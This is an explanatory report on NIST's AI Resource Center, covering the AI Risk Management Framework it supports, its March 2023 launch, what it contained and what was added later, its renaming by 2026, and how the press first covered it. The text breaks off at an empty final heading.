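# The NIST Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center: its launch and purpose in March 2023

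## What is the AI Risk Management Framework, and why did it need supporting material?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), a website at airc.nist.gov, on 30 March 2023. The site is meant to help organisations apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released two months earlier. By November 2026, NIST was calling the site the "SI Resource Center" on its pages, though the abbreviation AIRC is still in use. SI stands for Super Intelligence, the federal government's new term for AI.

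### NIST and the order from Congress

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's (2023) written testimony to two House subcommittees, describes it as a non-regulatory agency whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. NIST can publish guidelines, run evaluations and help write technical standards, but it cannot order companies to follow its guidelines or fine those that don't.

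NIST developed the AI RMF in its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), where Tabassi led the work on trustworthy AI. ITL researches what information technology can and cannot do, builds tools to measure it, and works on standards in areas such as cybersecurity and privacy. NIST has done this kind of testing since the 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification.

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The relevant text, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Congress wanted the framework to include best practices and procedures for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also wanted common definitions of terms like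 transparency, safety and fairness, alignment with international standards where appropriate, and case studies of the framework in use, which could not be written until the framework existed.

Drafting the framework took 18 months. NIST says it received about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, missing the two-year deadline by 25 days.

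### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST wrote it for "AI actors", meaning any person or organisation with an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those who only deploy or operate one. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is an AI actor, as is the firm that trained it. Using the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can adopt only some parts of it.

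The first half of the document sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: it meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so over time;
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users and withstands unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with it can get information about the system and its outputs;
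- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means in context;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their own data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and an organisation may have to choose between a model that predicts better and one that people can interpret. NIST points out these trade-offs but leaves the organisation to settle them according to the setting and the values at stake.

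The second half holds the Core, which divides risk management into four functions, each split into categories and then subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web edition of that chapter, lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Work involved | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and culture across the whole organisation | 6 | 19 |
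| Map | The purpose, setting and likely effects of a particular system, leading to a first decision on whether to go ahead | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring the system, including for the seven characteristics | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranking the risks, responding to them and recovering from incidents | 4 | 13 |

A subcategory is a short statement of something that should be true of the organisation or its system. For example, MAP 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It gives no figure for tolerable risk and no method for setting one.

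NIST wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" because the same text had to serve organisations of every size, in every sector and under any country's law. Instructions detailed enough to guide a hospital would have been of little use to a mortgage lender.

The framework also needed supporting material because, as NIST acknowledged in it, experts had reached no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness". MEASURE 2.11, for example, is about evaluating fairness and bias, and NIST could hardly have prescribed one fairness test for everybody. NIST also conceded that a risk management framework might not yet be readily applicable in some settings where nobody has worked out how much risk is acceptable.

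### From outcome to practice: the inventory of AI systems

GOVERN 1.6 is one of the plainer subcategories. The outcome is that "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. Suppose a hospital group reads this and wants to act on it. It still has to decide:

- what counts as an AI system (a diagnostic model surely does, but what about bought-in scheduling software with a prediction feature somewhere inside it?);
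- whether to list every system or only the risky ones, and who judges which are risky;
- what to record about each system;
- who keeps the list, and out of whose budget;
- how often somebody checks that the list is still right.

The Playbook is NIST's companion to the framework, with suggested actions for achieving each outcome. Its page on the *Govern* function describes an inventory as an organised database of material about an organisation's AI systems. It might hold documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of people to contact. NIST suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. It prefers that organisations list every system, because a partial inventory may not have the value of a full one, but at a minimum they should list those that are high-risk or used in high-stakes settings. An organisation with a complete list can say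 how many models it is running and how many people they affect. The page also refers to a handbook on model risk from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, since model inventories are already common in traditional model risk management.

The four suggested actions give the hospital a starting point. Each begins with establishing a policy, and together the policies cover how to create and maintain the inventory, who looks after it, which systems go in, and what to record. But the hospital still has to write those policies and decide what counts as "high risk", so the scheduling software remains a doubtful case. The actions are a real help to someone who has never kept an inventory, but they don't do much to settle borderline cases.

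According to NIST's *Playbook FAQ*, the Playbook's suggestions are deliberately "specific but not too granular" so that they stay non-prescriptive. NIST does not expect anyone to carry out all of them or to work through them in order. Organisations may copy any portion into their own guidance.

### The Playbook's companions

NIST released a version of the Playbook for public comment on the same day as AI RMF 1.0. It announced in a bulletin that it was also publishing a Roadmap and the first two crosswalks. Keeping the Playbook separate let NIST update the two texts at different speeds. It planned to work comments into the Playbook twice a year and promised a formal review of the framework, with outside input, no later than 2028.

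A crosswalk is a table that matches the concepts of the AI RMF to those of another framework or standard. It should save work for organisations that already follow the other document. In a later crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, NIST matched GOVERN 1.6, which covers the inventory of AI systems, to that standard's items on data resources, tooling resources, and system and computing resources. A company that already keeps those records has some of its inventory done, but the match is loose because a record of computing resources is not a list of AI systems. Such a crosswalk helps readers find where two documents overlap, but it doesn't prove that satisfying one satisfies the other.

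Profiles apply the framework to a particular sector, technology or purpose. NIST's examples include hiring, fair housing and the use of large language models. The hospital might find its answer about the scheduling software in a health-care profile, which could list the kinds of system that belong in a hospital's inventory and which of them are high-risk. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it would like to, then plan its work from the gaps between them. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

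A use case is an organisation's account of how it applied the AI RMF. It can resemble a profile, but it is more of a report on experience, describing the problems the organisation had, how it handled them, the time and resources it needed, and whether the framework helped. These are the case studies Congress had asked for in the Act.

The Roadmap is NIST's list of priority work for advancing the AI RMF. NIST put ten items on it, and five of them call for material that many organisations could share:

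- crosswalks to related standards, as part of aligning the framework with international ones;
- tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standard methods for the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems;
- profiles;
- case studies;
- tutorials and other teaching material for different audiences.

The other five cover questions that still needed study, including how to set a reasonable risk tolerance and how to find out whether the framework works.

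The Roadmap covers work that NIST might do with others or that others might do alone, and NIST said its own part would depend partly on available resources. It said it would work with the wider community on TEVV, encouraged organisations and individuals to write their own profiles, and offered technical expertise to experts who would produce tutorials. Money may explain some of this caution. Congress had authorised $77.44 million for fiscal year 2023 for all of NIST's work under this part of the law, but an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money later, and Tabassi was still speaking of "limited resources" in October 2023. The practical case for a website is that readers would need one place to find material from so many possible contributors.

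### Plans for a resource center before March 2023

NIST had been planning such a place for at least a year. In the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 17 March 2022, a "Practice Guide" with examples was to be part of "a NIST AI Resource Center that is being established". The center would also hold toolkits, datasets, code and a knowledge base of terms.

By the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, the companion document had become the Playbook, which NIST was hosting temporarily on GitHub Pages. The center had its full name and its own page. NIST expected it to include a standards hub, a metrics hub and the terminology base, and expected outside contributions to make up "the bulk of the Resource Center content". Contributed resources had to be publicly available on the internet, and those from for-profit companies had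 to be free, though non-profit bodies could submit resources they charged for.

The terminology base addressed one of stakeholders' most common requests. At the end of September 2022, a NIST spokesperson told FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, that they had asked for clear and consistent guidance on AI terms. FedScoop's *NIST to establish online center for trustworthy and responsible AI resources* also reported that NIST was "finalizing plans" for the center and that industry and other agencies would contribute later.

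Comments on the second draft show how unsettled the vocabulary was. A reviewer from the consultancy Avanade objected that "accountable" describes people and organisations, not systems, that bias and privacy are not characteristics of AI systems, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan. NIST kept all these terms in version 1.0.

NIST announced the center in one sentence of its 26 January 2023 news release, writing that it "plans to launch a Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center" to help organisations put AI RMF 1.0 into practice. It gave no opening date or list of contents. In the framework, published the same day, NIST described the Playbook in the present tense as part of the Resource Center, although the center opened nine weeks later.

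## When was the Resource Center launched, by whom and for what purpose?

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched the AIRC on 30 March 2023, the date given on NIST's AI RMF page. The White House had announced the site a day earlier as part of the second Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments that the United States hosted with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia. President Biden held the first summit in December 2021.

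### The week of the launch

The US government held a day of related events in Washington on Tuesday 28 March, before the summit formally opened on the Wednesday. The programme in the European Commission's *Summit for Democracy 2023* lists nine of these events, on subjects like Ukraine, corruption, trade unions and the status of women, but none of their titles mentions AI.

White House officials began a press call at 5:34 that evening. Asked what to expect on emerging technology, an unnamed official said that NIST "is going to launch a new resource center on artificial intelligence" (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Day One*, 2023).

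On 29 March, the White House published a fact sheet, *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023), which listed the launch of the AIRC among its "key deliverables".

Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced the Resource Center's launch on Thursday 30 March at the American technology event, held at the Washington Convention Center (*Remarks of OSTP Director Arati Prabhakar at the Summit for Democracy*, 2023). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work, wrote in *New NIST Artificial Intelligence Resource Center Compiles Federal Guidance on AI* (2023) that the site "formally launched on March 30". Nextgov also reported a formal launch that Thursday in *NIST Debuts Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center* (2023). The word "formally" matters because NIST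 had had a page for the center since at least August 2022.

NIST's bulletin about the launch is undated, but it was out by Thursday morning. Roza (2023) copied its text to a Cloud Security Alliance forum in a post titled *NIST New Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center*, stamped 10:34 am with no time zone.

FedScoop's *NIST launches new trustworthy artificial intelligence resource center* gives a different day, placing the launch "during the White House Summit for Democracy Tuesday". That is almost certainly a mistake, since a White House official still referred to the launch in the future tense on Tuesday evening, and the summit had not formally opened.

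The bulletin may explain part of the mistake. NIST wrote that the launch "was announced during the White House Summit for Democracy held this week", without naming a day. FedScoop treated the announcement as the launch, and could have taken the day from Tuesday's events or from the evening briefing. It may have counted the summit from Tuesday, as MeriTalk, another outlet that covers government technology, did when it placed Prabhakar's 30 March speech on the third day. FedScoop gave no source for the day, so this is a guess.

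### How the White House presented the site

The White House divided its fact sheet into three parts: internet freedom, the misuse of technology by authoritarian governments, and emerging technologies. It put the AIRC in the third, which opens with the benefits of automated systems, such as helping farmers grow food and predicting the paths of storms. There the White House also warned of risks to human rights and said that innovation must not come "at the price of democratic values".

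The White House named several earlier documents as the basis for this work. One was the AI RMF. Another was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that OSTP had released in October 2022. The others included an executive order from February 2023 that directed federal agencies to root out bias in their use of AI. After these came four deliverables:

- a national strategy for sharing and analysing data while protecting privacy;
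- national research objectives for digital assets;
- the launch of the AIRC;
- international competitions for "democracy-affirming technologies", including a joint US–UK prize for privacy tools.

The administration presented the Resource Center, a website about risk management, as part of its case that democracies can develop AI without giving up human rights. In its bulletin, NIST mentioned the summit once, as the place of the announcement, and otherwise wrote about standards, measurement and managing risks to "individuals, organizations, and society".

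NIST launched the center to coincide with the summit but had been planning it for at least a year, so the idea did not come from the summit. The White House headed its list "announced or highlighted", so it could include older projects such as the competitions, which dated from the first summit. NIST probably chose 30 March to coincide with the technology event, though it did not say so.

The AIRC was also a minor item that week. In a second briefing on Wednesday afternoon, the White House's *Background Press Call Previewing Day Two of the Summit for Democracy* (2023), officials talked at length about commercial spyware. On AI, they mentioned the AI RMF but not the new site. Prabhakar devoted three sentences to the site, saying it "will" include standards, measurement methods, metrics and data sets, whereas the fact sheet a day earlier had described such resources as already available.

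### The stated aims

NIST and the White House gave five aims for the AIRC between them, though no single document has all five in so many words.

The AIRC was meant to put material in one place. NIST's bulletin calls it "a one-stop-shop for foundational content, technical documents, and toolkits", the White House used almost the same words, and Prabhakar called it "a central resource". NIST also wanted a place to keep its own technical and policy documents related to the framework, along with outside work on trustworthy AI that it had funded.

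The aim most closely tied to the framework was to help organisations put it into practice. NIST wrote in *About the Center*, a page on the site, that it had developed the AIRC to "support and operationalize" the AI RMF and the Playbook. For the hospital group with its inventory of AI systems, that would mean turning a written outcome into a list that somebody maintains. In the bulletin, NIST promised more broadly to help with trustworthy and responsible approaches "such as those described in" the AI RMF, which leaves room for other methods.

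International alignment appears as an aim in the White House fact sheet and on NIST's page on the framework, but not explicitly in the bulletin. On its page, NIST wrote that the AIRC "will facilitate implementation of, and international alignment with, the AI RMF". Read literally, this means bringing other countries' approaches closer to the American framework. Congress had asked for something closer to the reverse, a framework that aligned with international standards where appropriate.

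NIST may have wanted both influence and alignment. Tabassi told Congress in October 2023 that including foreign experts made NIST's work more likely to shape how others approached AI standards and guidelines, and made alignment easier. A crosswalk would serve either purpose, since it can be read in either direction.

NIST also wanted people to use the same words for the same things. It described the AIRC in the bulletin as part of an effort to "promote a shared understanding and improve communication" among people trying to put trustworthy AI into practice. The site's glossary was the obvious tool for this. Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist who worked on the AI RMF, explained the need in FedTech's *NIST's Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023). She said most thinking about AI was about performance, while trustworthy AI had "a lot of different language and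 terms". An engineer might be unsure, for example, what a lawyer or a risk officer means by "fair".

NIST's most ambitious aim for the site, stated in *About the Center*, was to provide "a common forum for all AI actors to engage and collaborate". NIST said there that the site would grow into an interactive space for sharing case studies, profiles and teaching material. The bulletin describes a more modest page of events and ways to engage with NIST, and says the site will expand with contributions "from NIST and others".

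Schwartz told FedTech that the AIRC was a community effort, unlike NIST's ordinary website for the AI RMF. As an example, she said several users had asked for a PDF of the Playbook, which was available as a spreadsheet, and NIST released one. This suggests NIST was listening to its readers, but a forum would also need AI actors to work with one another.

### The intended users

In its bulletin, NIST named "industry, government, and academic stakeholders" as the AIRC's users. *About the Center* lists the same three groups, "both in the U.S. and internationally", and describes them as driving technical and scientific innovation in AI. Prabhakar mentioned only "AI creators".

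These descriptions fit a software company or a university laboratory better than the hospital group, which buys its AI systems. But the hospital group was an intended user too, because it is an AI actor and NIST wrote on the AIRC's home page, which Nextgov quoted at the launch, that the site "supports all AI actors".

Civil society groups are less clearly included. Tabassi told Congress that NIST had consulted non-profits representing civil society and consumers while writing the framework, but neither the bulletin nor *About the Center* lists these groups alongside industry, government and academia. They could still read everything on the site, and a non-profit that works on AI systems could count as an AI actor.

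### The people behind it

NIST signed the bulletin as "NIST Information Technology Laboratory". Jim St. Pierre was the laboratory's acting director at the time, according to a newsletter for Congress from NIST (2023). The AIRC had no mailbox of its own, so questions went to AIframework@nist.gov, which NIST also used for the AI RMF and its other work on trustworthy AI. The site's 2026 home page still lists that address.

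Neither the bulletin nor *About the Center* names a director for the AIRC. The closest equivalent was Elham Tabassi, who led the trustworthy and responsible AI programme to which the site belonged. She had held that role since at least September 2022, when *Trustworthy AI* (Tabassi, 2022) listed her as the programme's lead and the laboratory's chief of staff. By June 2023 she was the laboratory's associate director for emerging technologies.

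The AIRC's practical purpose fit the direction Tabassi had been taking NIST's work. According to TIME's *Elham Tabassi*, she was an electrical engineer who, before Congress ordered the framework, had proposed moving the discussion of AI's effects from principles to practical policy.

Schwartz described the everyday work to FedTech. Her Trustworthy and Responsible AI team, which had worked on the AI RMF and the Playbook, helped run the site alongside its other work. The team worked with an "AIRC design team" to put new content in context and make it easy to find. Schwartz did not say how many designers there were or whether they had other duties.

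### Powers, money and legal basis

The AIRC gave NIST no new powers. The AI RMF stayed voluntary, and NIST could not use the site to inspect a company's AI systems. NIST also did not offer certification there.

NIST had editorial control over the material people chose to submit to the site. FedTech reported that outside documents had to be within the AIRC's scope, and that NIST would review use cases before publishing them.

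The AIRC does not appear to have had its own budget, staff allocation or legal mandate. The bulletin, *About the Center* and Tabassi's testimony give no figures for its cost or staff. *VCAT Briefing* (Tabassi, 2023) presented NIST's AI programme to the agency's outside advisory committee in June 2023. Its one slide on the AIRC showed some of the center's contents but no budget or staff.

Published figures for the rest of NIST give only an idea of scale. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reported that the agency had about 3,400 staff and just over $1.6 billion a year. NIST's fiscal year 2024 budget request included $5 million for AI research, mainly to continue developing benchmarks with outside partners. In an interview published by The Post-Journal (2024), Tabassi said that NIST's AI team had "more than a dozen people" and was growing. If the AIRC depended on that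 team, the team can have spent only a small part of its time on it.

Tabassi's testimony of October 2023 is the clearest evidence on the AIRC's legal basis. She said that NIST had developed the AI RMF "as directed by" the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, but she said only that NIST had "established" the AIRC to support the framework and the Playbook. Congress had asked for some of the material NIST planned to put there, including definitions and case studies, but creating a website for it seems to have been NIST's own choice. President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST many new tasks, came seven months after the launch.

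The AIRC, a website with material for organisations managing their own risks, is separate from the AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up later in 2023. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a plan that NIST (2025) presented in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates AI models and makes voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute also had its own allocation, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) puts at $10 million for fiscal year 2024.

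## What did the site contain at launch, and which promised parts followed?

NIST opened the AIRC with the AI RMF, the Playbook and a glossary, and said more would follow. By 2026 it had added use cases and a large collection of metrics, but the site's menu still had no standards tracker or section for data sets.

### On opening day

NIST's launch bulletin and Nextgov's account of the home page together give these contents:

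- AI RMF 1.0;
- the first complete version of the Playbook;
- the Roadmap, shown as a graphic on the home page;
- a beta version of the glossary, in a spreadsheet;
- a place for NIST's technical and policy documents;
- a section on events and other news, such as training workshops and research by visiting fellows.

NIST had already published the framework and the Roadmap in January, so the complete Playbook was the main new item. The documents section probably held little at launch. NIST wrote in the bulletin that the center "will be" a repository for such documents, and listed "structured access" to them on the About page among the improvements it expected "in the coming months".

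The glossary was a beta because NIST was still working out how to show the relationships between terms. A spreadsheet that defines "bias" and "fairness" in separate rows leaves readers to figure out how the two connect. NIST said it would later produce a final glossary using comments from the community.

### Looking up GOVERN 1.6

According to the bulletin, readers could filter the Playbook by function, topic and AI actor role. Suppose the hospital group's compliance officer wants help with GOVERN 1.6, the subcategory on keeping an inventory of AI systems. The Playbook has suggestions for each of the framework's 72 subcategories, and choosing the Govern function narrows the list to 19. Adding a topic or role leaves only the entries NIST has given that label, so an officer who picks "procurement" might see a different list from a colleague who picks "governance and oversight".

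GOVERN 1.6 is the sixth entry under the first Govern category. NIST divides each entry into four parts: an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing, and references. The questions for GOVERN 1.6 include who documents and maintains the inventory and how often to check that a system is still accurate and unbiased. The references include ModelDB, an open-source program for tracking versions of a model, and an annex to the engineering standard IEEE 1012 that contains a scheme for grading systems by risk. This text is from the site in 2026, but it cites a web page that NIST last consulted on 5 January 2023, so the officer would probably have read much the same at launch.

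The officer still needs to know which systems are "high risk", and GOVERN 1.3 is more useful for that because it gives a method. NIST suggests multiplying a system's impact by its likelihood and placing the score on a scale, which could be as simple as red, amber and green. With invented scores out of five, the hospital might give its scheduling software 1 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which makes 4, and a diagnostic model 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, which makes 10. If the hospital lists every system that scores 5 or more, the inventory will include the diagnostic model but not the scheduling software. The hospital has to choose both the scores and the cut-off.

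Filtering by function keeps GOVERN 1.3 and 1.6 on the same list. A narrower topic filter could hide one of them, depending on how NIST labels them.

Readers can also sort and filter the spreadsheet version of the Playbook. FedTech reported in September 2023 that the PDF version was 210 pages long. The officer could search the PDF for "inventory" but could not filter it by role.

It is unclear whether the online filters still exist. On a page of its main website last updated in February 2025, NIST (2022) states that the version of 30 March 2023 "includes options for filtering or tailoring information". But on the AIRC's Playbook page in 2026, NIST wrote that future online versions "may include" such options. The AIRC page may be out of date, since NIST also promises Playbook updates there about twice a year, as it planned in January 2023, but promises them "as needed" on the main website.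 NIST could equally have lost the filters in a redesign.

### Conflicting accounts of the tracker and the metrics hub

NIST's texts from the launch are also inconsistent about whether two larger parts of the site were already available: a tracker of AI standards around the world and a metrics hub for TEVV, the testing and evaluation of AI systems. In the bulletin, NIST wrote that the AIRC "includes access to" both. But according to Nextgov, the home page listed a standards hub and metrics resources among the additions NIST expected "in the coming months".

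The About page is inconsistent about whether the standards and metrics hubs were already available. In the first paragraph, NIST describes the AIRC as already serving as a "repository hub for standards, measurement methods and metrics, and data sets". Two paragraphs later, it says the standards hub and the metrics hub will follow in the coming months.

The later date is almost certainly right. In September 2023 FedTech reported that the metrics hub was "coming soon", and on 18 October Tabassi told Congress that NIST would add the standards tracker "in the coming months". NIST would hardly have promised these features in the autumn if they had already opened in the spring. "Access to" might have meant a placeholder page or links to other websites, but NIST had described plans in the present tense before, as it did in January with the Resource Center itself.

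In her testimony, Tabassi listed "a repository hub for measurement methods and metrics" among the site's existing contents, only a month after FedTech had called the hub forthcoming. NIST may have opened some version of it in between, but her sentence closely follows the About page's wording, so it is weak evidence that the hub was working.

### What happened to each promised part

The table gives the earliest promise of each part and the part's latest known status. Some promises date from the 2022 drafts of the AI RMF.

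| Promised part | First promise | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics hub | August 2022 | Open by 2026 as the AI Metrology Center |
| Use cases | March 2023 | Online by January 2025 |
| Software tools | March 2022 | Listed with individual metrics and methods in the Metrology Center |
| Standards tracker | August 2022 | Absent from the 2026 menu |
| Data sets | March 2022 | No section in the 2026 menu, though the Metrology Center describes some benchmarks |
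| Role-based view of the site | March 2023 | Still a promise on the About page |
| Final glossary | March 2023 | A glossary is online, with no sign of a final edition |

The AI Metrology Center, the site's metrics hub, is the most substantial addition. It lists metrics, which give a number, and measurement methods, which are ways of testing. Each entry has a short definition and labels for the relevant AI RMF characteristics, stages of the AI life cycle and main kind of TEVV. Most also have references, and some list tools. For example, the entry on testing whether an AI agent misuses the software connected to it lists nine tools. Other entries describe well-known benchmarks like SWE-bench, which tests software engineering, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

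The center lists several definitions of fairness, and a model can meet one while failing another. For example, a hospital might use a model to choose which patients get a follow-up call. From two groups of 100 patients, all of the same age and with the same diagnosis, the model picks 30 from the first group and 10 from the second. It fails "conditional statistical parity", under which people alike in the chosen features should have the same chance of a positive outcome. But it can pass "treatment equality", which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. In the first group, the model might miss four patients who needed a call and pick two who didn't. In the second, it might miss two and wrongly pick one. The ratio would then be 2 in both groups.

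NIST does not tell the hospital which definition to adopt. It also states that it does not endorse the metrics, methods and tools it lists or vouch for their suitability. It gives conventional thresholds for a few entries. For example, Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two group averages, counts as small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

Anyone can propose an entry, though the process was still new in November 2026. A contributor submits one file describing a single metric or method through GitHub, a website for sharing code. People who don't write code can use a guide in the browser, which NIST says takes about half an hour. Reviews are public, and NIST warns contributors not to send confidential information.

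In September 2023 FedTech expected the first use cases within weeks, from agencies, companies and foreign governments. The exact date they arrived is uncertain, but by January 2025 NIST's main page on the AI RMF linked to a use case page. NIST's *Use Cases* sorts them under government, industry and academia. NIST says there that it "does not validate or endorse" any organisation's approach, so its review before publication does not guarantee that the approach worked. NIST also invites civil society groups to contribute, although the page has no heading for them.

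NIST never said much about what the standards tracker would do. Washington Technology's *NIST plans new risk evaluation methods and standards tracking for AI* (2023) noted that Tabassi gave the committee no details of the data the tracker would collect. She said NIST's planned additions were meant to help people, particularly small and medium-sized businesses, apply the AI RMF. A small firm might use such a tracker to find out which standards apply to its product and which are still in draft.

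The tracker does not appear in the site's 2026 menu. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a slide deck from a March webinar, does not mention it either, though it would have been an obvious place to do so. The slides cover dozens of standards, with some lists marked "not comprehensive", and refer the audience to the AIRC only for its crosswalks.

A crosswalk is a poor substitute for the tracker because it doesn't follow a standard through drafting. Meanwhile, NIST has worked on writing standards through its "Zero Drafts" project, in which it prepares early texts with public comment and then submits them to standards bodies. It had proposed four topics and was producing documents on two: testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and the documentation of data sets and models. NIST does not say that this work replaced the tracker.

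**Data sets.** Tabassi promised "a curated selection of public data sets". The Metrology Center meets a small part of that promise, since some of its benchmarks contain data, including a collection of labelled faces for testing facial recognition. But the AIRC has no section where a user could look for data on, say, hospital admissions.

NIST planned a role-based view that would let visitors tailor the whole site to their role or expertise, rather than only filter the Playbook. ANSI (2023) described this "interactive, role-based experience" as a future improvement, and FedTech still did so in September. The menu offers no such view. The Metrology Center's labels are the closest feature, but they sort entries by the kind of measurement, which helps a tester more than a compliance officer.

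The glossary had more than 800 terms by September 2023, according to FedTech. It remains on the site, but NIST does not appear to have announced the final edition it promised in the bulletin.

### The site's name and purpose in 2026

By 4 September 2026, the home page had a shorter name for the site, the "NIST AI Resource Center", and a shorter statement of purpose. NIST wrote that it had developed the site to help people put the AI RMF into practice. The site also offered documents, software tools and guidance for TEVV. The description no longer mentioned a "one-stop-shop", a common forum for AI actors or users outside the United States.

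NIST gave neither a date nor a reason for the new name. The old name doesn't help date the change, because NIST left it on other pages. The About page still has the full name and the broader aims of 2023, including the additions due "in the coming months". In April 2026 the use case page also invited questions about the "Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center".

One section of the menu held the AI RMF, the Playbook, the Roadmap, the use cases and the crosswalks. The glossary, the Metrology Center and the technical reports each had their own entry. The events page from the launch had no entry, although NIST had used it in 2023 to publicise a working group on generative AI that attracted about 1,000 participants.

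The technical reports made the site useful for more than the framework. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) directs readers to the AIRC for the agency's other AI publications. In September 2026, the home page featured a 2025 edition of that plan, draft guidance on secure software development and a report on ARIA, a NIST programme for evaluating AI systems. ARIA's pilot combined data from expert annotators and human testers.

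### The revision of the AI RMF

The site's central framework is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary*, the web edition of the framework's opening pages, had a notice about this above the unchanged 2023 text.

NIST had not set a publication date for the revised AI RMF. NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" under "Looking Ahead" in slides dated 27 March 2026, and the August notice said only that a revised version was in progress.

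Some of the changes will affect the Core. Under the category GOVERN 3, for example, organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. NIST will have to reword or drop that category, then change the matching Playbook entries and any crosswalk that cites it. NIST has said it will update the Playbook only after the framework. GOVERN 1.6 mentions none of the three subjects, so the hospital's work on its inventory should still be useful.

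### "Super intelligence" on NIST's pages

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". By the next day, NIST had posted a notice on the page for ITL's AI programme, now the "ITL SI Program", that it was updating its communications to use the term "super intelligence" as directed.

Other parts of the agency soon began using the new term. NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* describes the part of ITL that leads the programme. NIST asks members of its AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations, for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". NIST announced in its news list that CAISSI, its separate center for evaluating models, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about "SI-Driven Uplift".

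NIST has only partly changed "AI" to "SI", and some entries use both. On the programme page, the text under the heading "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" begins "Using SI". The page also keeps "AI" in the names of the AI RMF and the team responsible for it. On the AIRC, NIST introduced the Metrology Center in November 2026 as part of the "SI Resource Center (AIRC)" and referred to "trustworthy SI", but later on the same page it invited submissions of "AI metrics". Finding this material on NIST's websites may therefore require searching for both terms.

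## How was the Resource Center first received?

Press and business coverage of the AIRC in March and April 2023 was brief and friendly and mostly repeated NIST's announcement. None of the writers described trying the site on an AI system. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the AIRC from 2023 or 2024, and the published criticism from those years is about the AI RMF, not the website.

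### The federal technology press

Nextgov described the AIRC as a library of federal guidance, FedScoop as a research office and MeriTalk as a resource for federal agencies.

Nextgov described the site too broadly when it called it a repository for "much of the current federal guidance on AI". In its launch bulletin, NIST promised a repository for its own documents and for outside work it had funded. Other federal guidance, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, came from the White House. Nextgov also called the Playbook "previously-issued", though NIST had released only a version for comment in January and published the first complete version with the site.

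Nextgov added context that NIST had left out, writing that the AIRC would support good practice "absent overarching federal law". The United States had no general AI law at the time, so a company might well look to NIST for guidance, though a voluntary site could not replace a law.

FedScoop wrote that NIST would work "through the new research office", but the AIRC was a website that existing staff ran alongside their other work. The mistake is understandable, since "center" usually means a place where people work. A FedScoop reader might have expected a team that studied AI systems rather than the documents and shared mailbox NIST was offering.

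FedScoop also wrote that the AIRC would track "regulatory standards". But NIST had promised a tracker of "AI standards around the globe", and technical standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. FedScoop described the timing more accurately than NIST's bulletin did, writing that NIST "will operate" the tracker and the metrics hub.

MeriTalk's first sentence described the Resource Center as a repository "for Federal agencies". MeriTalk was probably writing for its own readers, many of whom work in government, but the description is too narrow. A hospital's compliance officer who read no further could have concluded that the site was not for them. Later in the article, MeriTalk quoted NIST's statement that the site "supports all AI actors".

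### How one description spread

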